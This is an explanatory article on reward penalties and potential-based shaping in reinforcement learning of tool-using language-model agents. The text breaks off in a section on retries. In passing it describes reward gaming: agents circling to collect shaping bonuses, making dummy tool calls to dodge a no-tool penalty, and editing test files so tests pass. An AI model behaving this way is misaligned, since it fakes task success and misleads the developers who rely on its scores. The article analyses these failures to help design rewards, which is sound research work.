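# Penalties for repetition, failed tool calls and missing tool use in reinforcement learning of language-model agents

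## How language-model agents are trained and where penalties enter

A language-model agent is a language model that works in turns, writing text and tool calls and reading what the tools return, until it gives a final answer. The tools are programs such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a command line. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

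The score should measure whether the agent did the task. Many developers also subtract points for repeated text or actions, failed tool calls, and answers given without any tool call. They hope these penalties will speed up learning or keep it stable, but a penalty also changes what training rewards. Some added reward terms provably leave the best policy for the task unchanged (policy invariance), but a flat deduction has no such guarantee.

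### A rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final answer. The prompt contains the task, instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually some reasoning first and then a tool call in a fixed syntax. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* gives the example of the Qwen3 models, which write each call between an opening and a closing tag. The closing tag stops generation. The software around the model, known as the harness, parses the text between the tags, runs the tool with the given arguments, and appends the result to the conversation. The model then writes its next turn, which can use that result. The loop ends when the agent gives its final answer, when it reaches a limit on turns, or when a test shows that the problem is solved.

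A tool call can fail before or during execution. A malformed call cannot be parsed or breaks the tool's schema, so the tool never runs. An execution failure is a well-formed call that returns an error when it runs. In one rollout shown in *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), the model wrote a Python function to evaluate a sixth-degree polynomial at −2 by Horner's method. The interpreter returned a type error, and the model rewrote the code and reached the right answer. Li and colleagues deliberately return such error messages to the model, cut to their last line, because they expect it to write better code after reading them. A penalty on failed calls would have lowered this rollout's reward even though the model corrected its mistake.

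Reinforcement learning describes the process in terms of states, actions and episodes. For a model that writes a single reply, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the episode as the whole reply. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an agent, the episode is the rollout. Wolfe points out that the state then also includes any files or databases that tool calls can change, and that the same call may return different results at different times. The agent sees only part of this state, such as a directory listing rather than the whole disk. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, therefore treats the model's complete response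 in one turn as the action. Both definitions of an action are in use because the training update works on tokens, while a tool call succeeds or fails as a unit.

The text of a rollout includes both what the model generates (its reasoning, tool calls and answer) and the results the tools return. Training should adjust only how the model generates its own text. *GEAR* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tool output stays in the state, where the model can read it, but a mask removes it from the training signal. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, warns that training without the mask teaches the model to predict the search engine's output as though the model had chosen it. Li and colleagues found that masking made their training markedly more stable.

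### The outcome reward and how the model learns from it

The outcome reward is the reward for the result of the task. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a typical one in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, where they train agents to fix bugs in code repositories. Only the final patch earns a reward, which is 1 if the patch passes every test that the bug made fail and every test that already passed, and 0 otherwise.

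Such an outcome reward is hard to fool but sparse. Zhang cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, with a single pass or fail as the only training signal for the whole attempt. The reward can rank a successful rollout above a failed one, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, but it cannot distinguish useful calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same rollout.

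The method that turns such scores into weight updates is the policy gradient. In words: make the tokens of better-than-expected rollouts more probable and the tokens of worse-than-expected rollouts less probable, in proportion to how much better or worse they were. As a formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ A_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J(θ) for the average reward the model gets with those weights, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) for the probability that the model gives to token a_t in state s_t. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. The advantage A_t determines how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if A_t is negative. The sum is over the tokens the model wrote, and E is the average over many rollouts.

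Calculating an advantage requires a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this work, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Li and colleagues sample 16 per problem. A rollout's advantage is positive if its reward is above the average and negative if it is below. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the effect of a penalty. If all 16 rollouts fail, they get the same outcome reward, so the outcome reward provides no training signal for that prompt. Hard tasks produce many such groups, which is a large part of the reason for adding other reward terms.

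### The composite reward

Put together, the usual additions give a reward of this form:

R = R_task − a·(repetition) − b·(failed calls) − c·(no tool call)

R_task is the outcome reward. The repetition term may be a count of repetitions or the share of the text that is repeated. The failed-call term counts malformed calls, execution failures or both. The last term is 1 if the rollout contains no tool call and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the weights a, b and c. Each penalty addresses a problem that people have seen in real agents.

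Repetition is penalized because agents can get stuck making the same tool call. The standard harness appends a failed call and its error message to the conversation, on the assumption that the model will read the error and try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of writing the failed call again rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. About 83% of the effect came from having the call's text in the context, which these models tend to copy. Larger models may well cope better. Agents also loop when nothing in the context records that a call failed. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained dialogue agents with plain GRPO and found an exactly repeated tool call in about 70% of dialogues in one such setting, because a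 model with little randomness left in its choices wrote the same call again.

*ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of unparseable output. Its agent answers questions about long videos and can request close-ups of chosen segments. The model was first taught a call syntax by imitation, and it followed that syntax almost perfectly when it always chose its most probable token. Reinforcement learning needs variety, so it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. Under sampling, the model reverted to a different tag from its earlier training and left tags unclosed, and the average format score fell to about 0.1 out of 1. The harness cannot run a call that it cannot parse, so those rollouts provided no usable information about whether the tool helped.

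In the same experiments, the number of tool calls dropped to nearly zero within seven training steps, while task accuracy swung between 0.45 and 0.74. The model could answer many questions from the overview frames it received at the start, so the outcome reward gave it little incentive to call tools. A no-tool penalty adds that incentive, but it also punishes an agent that rightly skips the tool because the overview is enough. Some developers therefore restrict the penalty, as in *MATCH* (2026), which gives a fixed negative reward only when a call that the task requires is missing.

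The weights determine how much these terms count relative to success at the task. Li and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 if the code did not run. In a group of four rollouts, one for each combination of answer and code outcome, the rewards are 1, 0.5, −1 and −1.5, and the average is −0.25. The correct answer with broken code is still 0.75 above the average, so training makes it more likely, though less so than the correct answer with working code, which is 1.25 above.

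Deployed systems do not always add the terms up. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of two coding agents with these rewards:

| Event | Reward | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call or broken chat format | −0.1 | last turn only |
| Agent stops before a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 | whole rollout |
| Time-out or step limit | 0 | whole rollout |
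| Tests pass / fail | 1 / 0 | whole rollout |
| A tool call returns an error | −0.05 | tokens of that step |

The first four checks run in order, and the first one to fail sets the reward. A correct patch made with too few tool calls would score −0.1, lower than the 0 given to a wrong patch made with enough. Poolside tuned the minimum to catch agents that give up before verifying their work, and few genuine solutions to repository-sized bugs are likely to need fewer calls than that. On easier tasks, the rule could penalize an agent that solves the problem correctly in only a few calls.

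There is some direct evidence that penalties stabilise training. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains an agent to check scientific claims, compared a coarse penalty for tool failures with a graded one that separates malformed turns, execution failures, repeated errors and bad endings. The graded penalty gave smoother curves for reward, loss and gradient size, but this comparison does not establish whether the agent trained with it solves more tasks.

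### Where a penalty attaches

The composite formula penalizes the whole rollout. The deduction lowers R, which is compared within the group to give an advantage, and GRPO applies that one advantage to every token the model wrote, as *Self-Credit* (2026) explains. Zhang points out that a single wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore penalizes dozens of correct later actions equally. The correct actions should recover, because they also occur in attempts without the error, but only over many rollouts. Some code assigns the reward to one particular token, which can make the penalty look as if it applies to that token alone. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), for example, adds up its repetition, format and correctness terms and assigns the total to the last valid token of the rollout. The penalty still applies to the whole rollout if, as is common, later rewards count in full for earlier tokens.

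A penalty can instead apply only to the turn in which the fault occurred. Poolside penalizes tool errors this way, with −0.05 per error. The company calls this per-token shaping, but every token of the failing step gets the same −0.05 and the other steps get none. Ruan and colleagues also penalize individual turns, but they add the penalty directly to the advantage of the turn's tokens instead of to the reward. A tool error counts −0.5 and an overlong response up to −0.5, but they clip the sum at −0.25. A single tool error reaches that limit, so an overlong response in the same turn adds no further penalty. They also penalize the whole rollout for responses that contain certain command-rejection messages.

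The smallest unit a penalty can attach to is a single token. This suits repetition best, because a program can identify the exact words that repeat earlier ones. The tokens responsible for a failed call often can't be identified, because the error comes back after the whole call and the cause may be an argument, the choice of tool or a misreading two turns earlier. *ProCredit* (2026) compared turn-level and token-level credit, using a reward for measurable progress on a task rather than a penalty. Giving each turn its own credit beat spreading the same credit across the turn's tokens by 8.3 percentage points of task completion in a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 points in one with 9 billion. At 35 billion the two were level. The token version added no information about which tokens mattered, so the result is evidence against assigning credit more precisely than the information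 supports, more than against token-level penalties in general.

### Decoding settings and real costs

The term "repetition penalty" can be confusing because it has an older meaning. In most software for running language models, it is a decoding setting that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This setting doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the operator switches it off. It also penalizes tokens that have to recur in every call, such as a tool's name and the brackets around its arguments. Gumaan tests a more selective method, which stops the decoder from producing the exact strings of calls that have already failed. A repetition penalty in training changes the weights, so it affects the agent in every later conversation, including those where the agent should repeat a call, such as to check again whether a long job has finished.

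A more important distinction is between shaping terms and penalties for things the user wants to avoid. A shaping term is a reward or penalty that a developer adds only to guide learning. The developer would not give up a single solved task to improve the quantity it measures. Users, however, do care about spending, waiting time and irreversible damage, and may well accept a slightly lower success rate to reduce them. Penalties for these belong in the objective. They should change which policy is best, so policy invariance would defeat their purpose.

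Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, treats effort as a real cost. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) the company explains that the time and resources an answer takes are part of the experience it is selling, and it subtracts a length penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the rollout, and k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. The slope is (1 + kx)^(−q), so each further unit of x adds less to the penalty than the one before. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit adds about eight times as much as the hundredth. This shape reflects the view that an extra minute annoys users more on a one-line fix than on a job that takes hundreds of tool calls anyway.

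A penalty for the same event can be shaping in one setting and reflect a real expense in another. Penalizing a failed call to a local sandbox is shaping, since the call wastes only a moment, but when a failed call to a paid service costs money, the deduction should match the price. Tool calls also cause delays that matter only during training. Li and colleagues measured 118 seconds per training step with no tool calls, 237 with at most one per problem and 288 with at most two, largely because processors sit idle while tools run. They set a hard cap on the number of calls to limit the delay. A penalty on each call would also have saved time, but it would have left the finished agent reluctant to use its tools even though the training delay no longer mattered.

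## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

Researchers saw side effects from added rewards long before they trained language models to call tools. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it find the goal, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

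The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle moving along a short chain of positions. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one move back earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this pair indefinitely and eventually collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move backward brings the pair's total to −2, the same as without the bonus.

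In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the trap on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse over 100 training episodes as it learned that it could collect this bonus without reaching the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99 per step, alternating between right and left forever is worth about 50, while the direct route is worth about 32.

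### The theorem and its proof

The general solution came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Then pay the agent for changes in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that an agent trained on R + F has the same optimal policies as an agent trained on the original reward R, even if the potential is a poor guide to the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar theorem to Porteus in 1975.

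The proof needs only addition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a rollout that stops after a finite number of steps, which is the case that matters for agents. Take a rollout of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted shaping terms are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. For a rollout of T steps with an original return of U, the shaped return is:

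U_Φ = U + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state is the prompt, so Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on what the agent writes. If the potential of the last state is zero, shaping changes the return of every rollout from that prompt by the same amount. Every policy's average return therefore changes by that amount too, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same.

The same cancellation works from any point in a rollout. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s before the agent chooses an action. Shaping lowers both by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same, as *Reward Shaping* points out. With exact baselines, a potential-based term would therefore not change the average direction of training.

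### What the converse covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), adding it makes a worse policy look optimal in some environment. It need not do so in every environment, though people often quote the result as if it did. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal model of an environment's states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.

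The proof of the converse constructs an environment in which the added term changes the optimal policy. Grześ points out that the early proofs used hand-picked transition probabilities, and that a developer who knows the real ones can find other terms that preserve the optimal policy. For example, in a task without an end, a term whose expected value is the same for every action in every state leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a method for converting exploration bonuses into a form that preserves the optimum, including bonuses that no potential function can express.

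A flat penalty on failed tool calls does not change the set of optimal policies for a task if none of those policies ever makes a failing call. The penalty leaves their scores unchanged and can only lower the scores of other policies. But a failed call is sometimes useful, for instance as the quickest way to find out whether a file exists. In that case, whether the best policy changes depends on the size of the penalty.

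A changed optimum does not always lead to bad behaviour. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a raw bonus on the cart-pole task, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The bonus rewarded pushing in the direction the pole leaned. It did less harm than on the grid, because the aim is to keep going as long as possible, and a cycle of leaning and correcting earns the bonus repeatedly while keeping the pole up. The bonus still changed the optimum, since a policy that held the pole perfectly vertical would solve the task but earn no bonus.

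Giving a bonus only once does not restore the guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for small grid puzzles. Some of these functions included penalties for stagnation, which are similar to repetition penalties. Wang and colleagues state that such rewards carry no guarantee of policy invariance, and that a one-time milestone bonus prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which of two trajectories the agent prefers.

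### Conditions for a language-model agent

The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of the rollout. Grześ shows what can go wrong otherwise, using an example with two possible endings. The first earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, entering the first ending gives a reward of 1000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The first ending therefore gives more reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as almost every discount factor used in practice is.

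If the harness stops an agent at its turn limit, the potential of the last state must also count as zero, even if that state has another value in rollouts that continue. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping normally subtracts a state's potential on the next step, but a stopped rollout has no next step. Without the zero, an agent cut off in a high-potential state would keep the shaping reward it received for reaching that state.

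Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but his 2017 paper explains why that fails. That change leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the total, so the problem only moves back one step. The potential of the final state has to be zero instead, which makes the last shaping reward equal to −Φ of the state before it. Any constant potential shared by all final states would also work without discounting, but with discounting a constant C adds γᵀC to the return, which depends on the length of the rollout.

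This condition also explains why a flat penalty per turn is not neutral. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01 per turn, the potential is 1 everywhere. This is valid shaping if the task never ends. If the task does end, valid shaping would require a penalty of 1 on the last turn instead of 0.01, so the agent could not reduce its total discounted penalty by stopping early. The flat penalty leaves out this larger final penalty, so it favours short rollouts.

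The discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the return. Language-model training often uses γ = 1, so later rewards count in full. If a developer adds a shaping term with γ = 0.99 to such a setup, the potentials no longer cancel, and the agent loses 0.01Φ(s) for every state it passes through. If the potential stays near 1 for 100 turns, the total loss is about 1, as much as the reward for solving the task.

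The potential may change during training, for example when it is estimated by a model that is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the term becomes F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), where Φ_t is the potential at time t, when the agent reaches s, and Φ_{t+1} is the potential when it reaches s′. In practice, the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must have the same value that was used when the agent entered it.

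An implementation can easily break this rule, as the algorithm in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) does. A language model splits a task into subgoals and scores how close each state is to the current subgoal, and the algorithm uses this score as the potential. When the agent enters a state, the algorithm adds the score for the old subgoal. If that state completes the subgoal, the next step subtracts the score for the new one. An agent that finishes a subgoal may therefore gain a score near 1 and lose only a score near 0. The difference is a bonus for completing subgoals, whether or not they are useful, and the invariance proof does not cover it. The paper's numerical check also left a potential of 1 on the terminal state. This did not change the best policy, but the test task had only one ending.

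A repetition penalty depends on past calls, but a potential has to be a function of the state, and the current contents of a disk do not show how often the agent has listed them. The state therefore has to include the history. Klassen describes an early case from the 1999 paper, a grid world in which the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order and the state included a record of the flags collected so far. A language-model agent needs little extra for this, since its state already contains everything it has written. If the harness trims old messages to save space, it has to keep the count separately. The guarantee holds even if the agent cannot see the count, because the shaping terms still cancel within each rollout.

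### A repetition penalty with a refund

With these conditions in place, a repetition penalty can be converted into a potential-based term. Let n(s) be the number of repeats so far, let ρ be the penalty for each, and set:

Φ(s) = −ρ·n(s), with Φ = 0 at the end of the rollout and γ = 1

A turn that repeats an earlier call raises n by one, so the shaping term is −ρ. Other turns leave n unchanged, so their shaping term is 0. On the last turn the potential rises from −ρN to zero, where N is the total number of repeats, and the agent gets ρN back. The table shows a five-turn rollout with ρ = 0.1.

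| Turn | What the agent does | Repeats so far | Potential after the turn | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a function name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Runs the same search | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Runs the same search | 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Opens a file | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | Gives its answer | 2 | 0 (end) | +0.2 |

The terms add up to zero. An ordinary repetition penalty makes the same deductions on turns 2 and 3 but never adds the 0.2 back, so this rollout scores 0.2 less than an equally successful one without repeats. The ordinary penalty is a shaping term whose final potential is −ρN instead of zero, which violates the condition that Grześ identified.

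The same construction works for a count of failed calls. For a no-tool penalty, the potential can be 0 until the first tool call and c afterwards. The agent then earns c on the first call and loses it on the last turn. Without that final deduction, the agent would keep c, which would reward it for calling a tool even when the task doesn't need one.

In plain GRPO, the refund makes the penalty have no effect on the model's updates, because the deductions and the refund cancel in each rollout's total reward. A potential-based term can influence learning only if the algorithm evaluates parts of the rollout separately, for example by using a learned estimate of V(s) to judge individual turns.

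Even then, the refund has to count towards the turns that incurred the deductions. If a developer attached the converted penalty to the tokens of each turn, as some of the systems described earlier do, the repeated searches on turns 2 and 3 would each receive −0.1 and the final answer would receive +0.2. Training would discourage the searches as an ordinary penalty does, and it would also reward stopping.

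With a discount below 1, the agent recovers part of its earlier penalties during the rollout. At γ = 0.99, each turn without a repeat earns 0.01·ρ·n. Once the agent has made more than 99 repeats, this amount exceeds the penalty for another repeat, so the immediate shaping term for a repeat becomes positive. The discounted total over the whole rollout is still correct. Müller and Kudenko derive the general version of this effect and warn that such wrongly signed rewards can misdirect exploration early in training.

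### Turning arbitrary rewards into potentials

Developers usually think in terms of actions, such as "do not repeat a call", and it can be hard to find a potential that expresses such a rule. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to let the computer find it. The developer supplies any reward R†, and the algorithm learns a second value function Φ(s, a) from its negative, −R†, alongside the main task. Once learned, this function satisfies on average:

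Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side has the form of a potential-based term, and the right side is the reward the developer wanted to add. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the method left the optimal policy unchanged if Φ started at zero. The converted bonus sped up learning considerably on the grid where the raw bonus had trapped the agent. On cart-pole, it beat the other shaping methods they tested.

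In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the flaw in the 2015 proof. When the shaping terms from time t onwards cancel, they leave −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the estimate at that time. The proof used the initial estimate Φ₀ instead, which is correct only for the first decision of the run. Later estimates are no longer zero and depend on the action as well as the state, so they raise the apparent value of some actions over others, which a potential that depends only on the state cannot do.

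There is a shorter way to see that something had to be wrong. If the converted term equals R† on average, adding it to R amounts to training on R + R†. So when adding R† changes the best policy, adding the converted term must change it too.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a grid of four squares, using advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The 2015 method did not find the best route, even when they raised the initial share of random moves from 10% to 50%. They then corrected the method by adding the current Φ back whenever the agent chose an action. The corrected agent eventually ignored the bad advice and found the goal efficiently. But with good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the correction subtracts more from the recommended actions than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

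In their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns the value of each action from the original reward, and the advice only biases which action it picks. The weight of this bias falls steadily to zero during training. In their tests, the agent recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice on the larger grid and on cart-pole. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports, from tests on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, that the approach works poorly in long episodes that demand a lot of exploration. Many agent tasks are also long and hard to explore, so success on small grids is weak evidence that the method would carry over to them.

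### Optimal policies and finite training runs

The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, not whether or how quickly a training run reaches one. Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start out higher by Φ. A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about the value of each state, which speeds up learning if it is good and can be corrected by enough experience if it is bad.

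Even a perfect potential can fail in a run of limited length. If Φ(s) equals the true optimal value of every state, the best action always earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent need not look ahead. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. It had not converged after 100,000 steps when all its Q-values started at −1 or at 1. With a start of −1, any bad action the agent tried first looked better than the untried best one. The agent learned quickly when the Q-values started at zero, and starting them at 0.01 made the result more stable.

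The gains can also be small in more complex systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared shaping methods on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal improvement in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which saves developers some work in tuning weights.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on the theorem to justify using a small, error-prone model to estimate the potential. They argue that its mistakes reduce the gain in learning speed without making the learned policy worse. This is true of the optimal policy, but if the training budget runs out before the agent reaches it, slower learning produces a worse agent.

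Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, including any that exploit flaws in the original reward. If an agent's optimal way to earn the outcome reward is to edit the test files so that the tests pass, that remains optimal after shaping.

For a language-model agent, early training may matter more than the eventual optimum. A model that soon stops calling a tool, as in the video experiments described earlier, gets no further evidence about whether the tool helps, even if the best policy would use it. An ordinary tool-use bonus might keep the model calling the tool long enough to learn from the results, but it risks rewarding calls that the task does not need. Under plain GRPO, a bonus with a refund avoids that risk but cannot keep the model from abandoning the tool, because it adds nothing to any rollout's total reward.

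## How large a penalty must be to change the best policy

An ordinary penalty has no refund at the end of the rollout, so its size determines whether it changes the best policy. Suppose an agent can choose between two strategies for a task, and strategy A succeeds more often than strategy B but also incurs more penalties. Let R be the gap between the reward for success and the reward for failure. R is 1 if those rewards are 1 and 0, and 2 if they are 1 and −1. B becomes the better strategy when:

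extra expected penalty of A > R × extra success probability of A

The thresholds below all follow from this inequality. It assumes that penalties count towards the total reward of the rollout.

### Failed calls

Let p₁ be the probability of success with a tool and p₀ the probability without it. The call fails with probability q, and each failure costs b. Measured from the reward for failure, using the tool is worth R·p₁ − b·q on average, and answering directly is worth R·p₀. The tool is the better choice only while:

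b < R(p₁ − p₀)/q

Take p₁ = 0.60, p₀ = 0.45, q = 0.4 and R = 1. The threshold is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. With a penalty of 0.3, the tool is worth 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 and still beats the direct answer's 0.45. With a penalty of 0.5 it is worth 0.40 and loses, although it solves a third more tasks. The threshold falls in proportion to how much the tool helps:

| Success with the tool | Gain over 0.45 without it | Penalty at which the tool stops paying |
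|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Poolside's penalty of 0.05 for a tool error, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests, is at the mild end of this range. If the penalty counted against the whole rollout, the tool would not be worth using only where it raises the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. The ToRL experiments tried a harsher deduction of 0.5 for code that did not run. Their rewards were 1 and −1, so R = 2, and at the same failure rate the tool would have to raise the success rate by at least 10 points to be worth using.

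Most training sets mix tasks where a tool helps a lot with tasks where it hardly helps. If one penalty applies to all of them, raising it makes the tool a bad choice first on the tasks where it hardly helps. The agent gives up the tool only where it adds less than b·q/R to the success rate, so the success rate on any such task falls by less than that amount.

In a long rollout, q is the expected number of failed calls rather than a probability. Fixing bugs by trial and error might raise an agent's success rate by 15 percentage points but involve six failed calls per rollout. The penalty outweighs this gain once it exceeds the threshold of 0.15/6 = 0.025 per failed call, which is small compared with a reward of 1.

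The developer hopes the agent will instead respond by writing its calls more carefully. If checking the arguments first cuts the failure rate from 0.4 to 0.1 without affecting success, any positive penalty makes checking the better strategy. The penalty at which the agent should abandon the tool also rises, from 0.375 to 1.5. Failed-call penalties are therefore safest where the agent can avoid the failures. If failures come from an unreliable service, or from a sensible test of whether a file exists, the agent can reduce them only by making fewer calls.

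A similar threshold applies to tool calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) show in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that the best policy calls a tool only if the gain in accuracy exceeds λ/R times the extra cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Without a penalty, a gain of one correct answer in 10,000 is enough to justify a call. They give this as one reason agents trained on outcomes alone overuse tools.

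Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, derive the same condition for an agent that watches live video. The agent can answer from the four most recent frames, zoom in, search earlier footage or wait for more. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.5, so R = 1.5. The penalty for using visual tokens is at most 0.03, so it can outweigh a gain in the probability of a correct answer of at most 0.03/1.5, or 2 percentage points.

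Even so, one of their two models never zoomed in after training with this penalty, unless they also rewarded it for finding useful evidence. They attribute such collapses to the condition above, that direct guesses earn more than tool calls when the tools add little. The threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because allowing the zoom raised the fully trained agent's accuracy on questions about the current scene from 55.6% to 66.3%. The original model had used the zoom on only 0.06% of questions, so it may have made too few attempts to learn that zooming helped.

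### Answering without a tool

A no-tool penalty c lowers the value of a direct answer from R·p₀ to R·p₀ − c. The agent can avoid the penalty by making a dummy call, such as asking a calculator for 1 + 1, and then giving the same answer it would have given directly, so its success rate is still p₀. If each call reduces the reward by k, the dummy call has a higher value than the direct answer whenever c exceeds k. If calls don't reduce the reward, any positive penalty is enough. The penalty can therefore make the agent call a tool without making it use the result.

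*RetroAgent* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind for an agent that plans how to synthesize molecules. A failed attempt scores −1.0 if the agent made at least one valid tool call of any kind, and −1.5 if it made none. The penalty does little harm there because the agent cannot complete a plan without tools, so there are no correct direct answers to penalize.

The incentive to call a tool does more harm when the agent cannot ignore the tool's output. If the output distracts the agent and lowers its accuracy by d, calling the tool still gives a higher expected reward when the no-tool penalty c exceeds R·d. Zeng and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost on easy arithmetic problems when a Python interpreter was available. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.28% to 95.01%, and Gemini 3 from 97.97% to 86.48%. With R = 1, the thresholds are about 0.043 and 0.115, so a no-tool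 penalty of 0.1 would make calling the distracting tool the better choice for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini 3.

These thresholds are rough. The models could choose whether to call the interpreter, and GPT-5.2 did so on only about one in ten problems, so calling it on every problem might lower accuracy more. On the other hand, Zeng and colleagues classed a problem as easy if the model had scored well on it without tools. Some of those good scores were due to luck, which makes the later drop look larger than it was.

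A bonus for calling a tool has the same effect as a no-tool penalty of the same size, because the two reward schemes differ only by a constant. Giving the bonus only for correct answers reduces the incentive to use a tool when it lowers accuracy, but does not remove it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-cropping tool. If a correct answer otherwise earns 1 and a wrong one 0, using the tool gives a higher expected reward whenever 1.1·p₁ > p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the model's accuracy with and without the tool. A model that is right 90% of the time without the tool should then use it even if its accuracy falls to 82%. In the experiment, the bonus increased both the gains from tool calls and the errors they caused.

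### Retrying a call that may work

Suppose a call to a database times out, and the same call would succeed with probability r if the agent repeated it. The result would raise the chance of solving the task from p₀ to p₁. With a penalty of ρ for repeating a call, a retry is worthwhile only while:

ρ < R·r·(p₁ − p₀)

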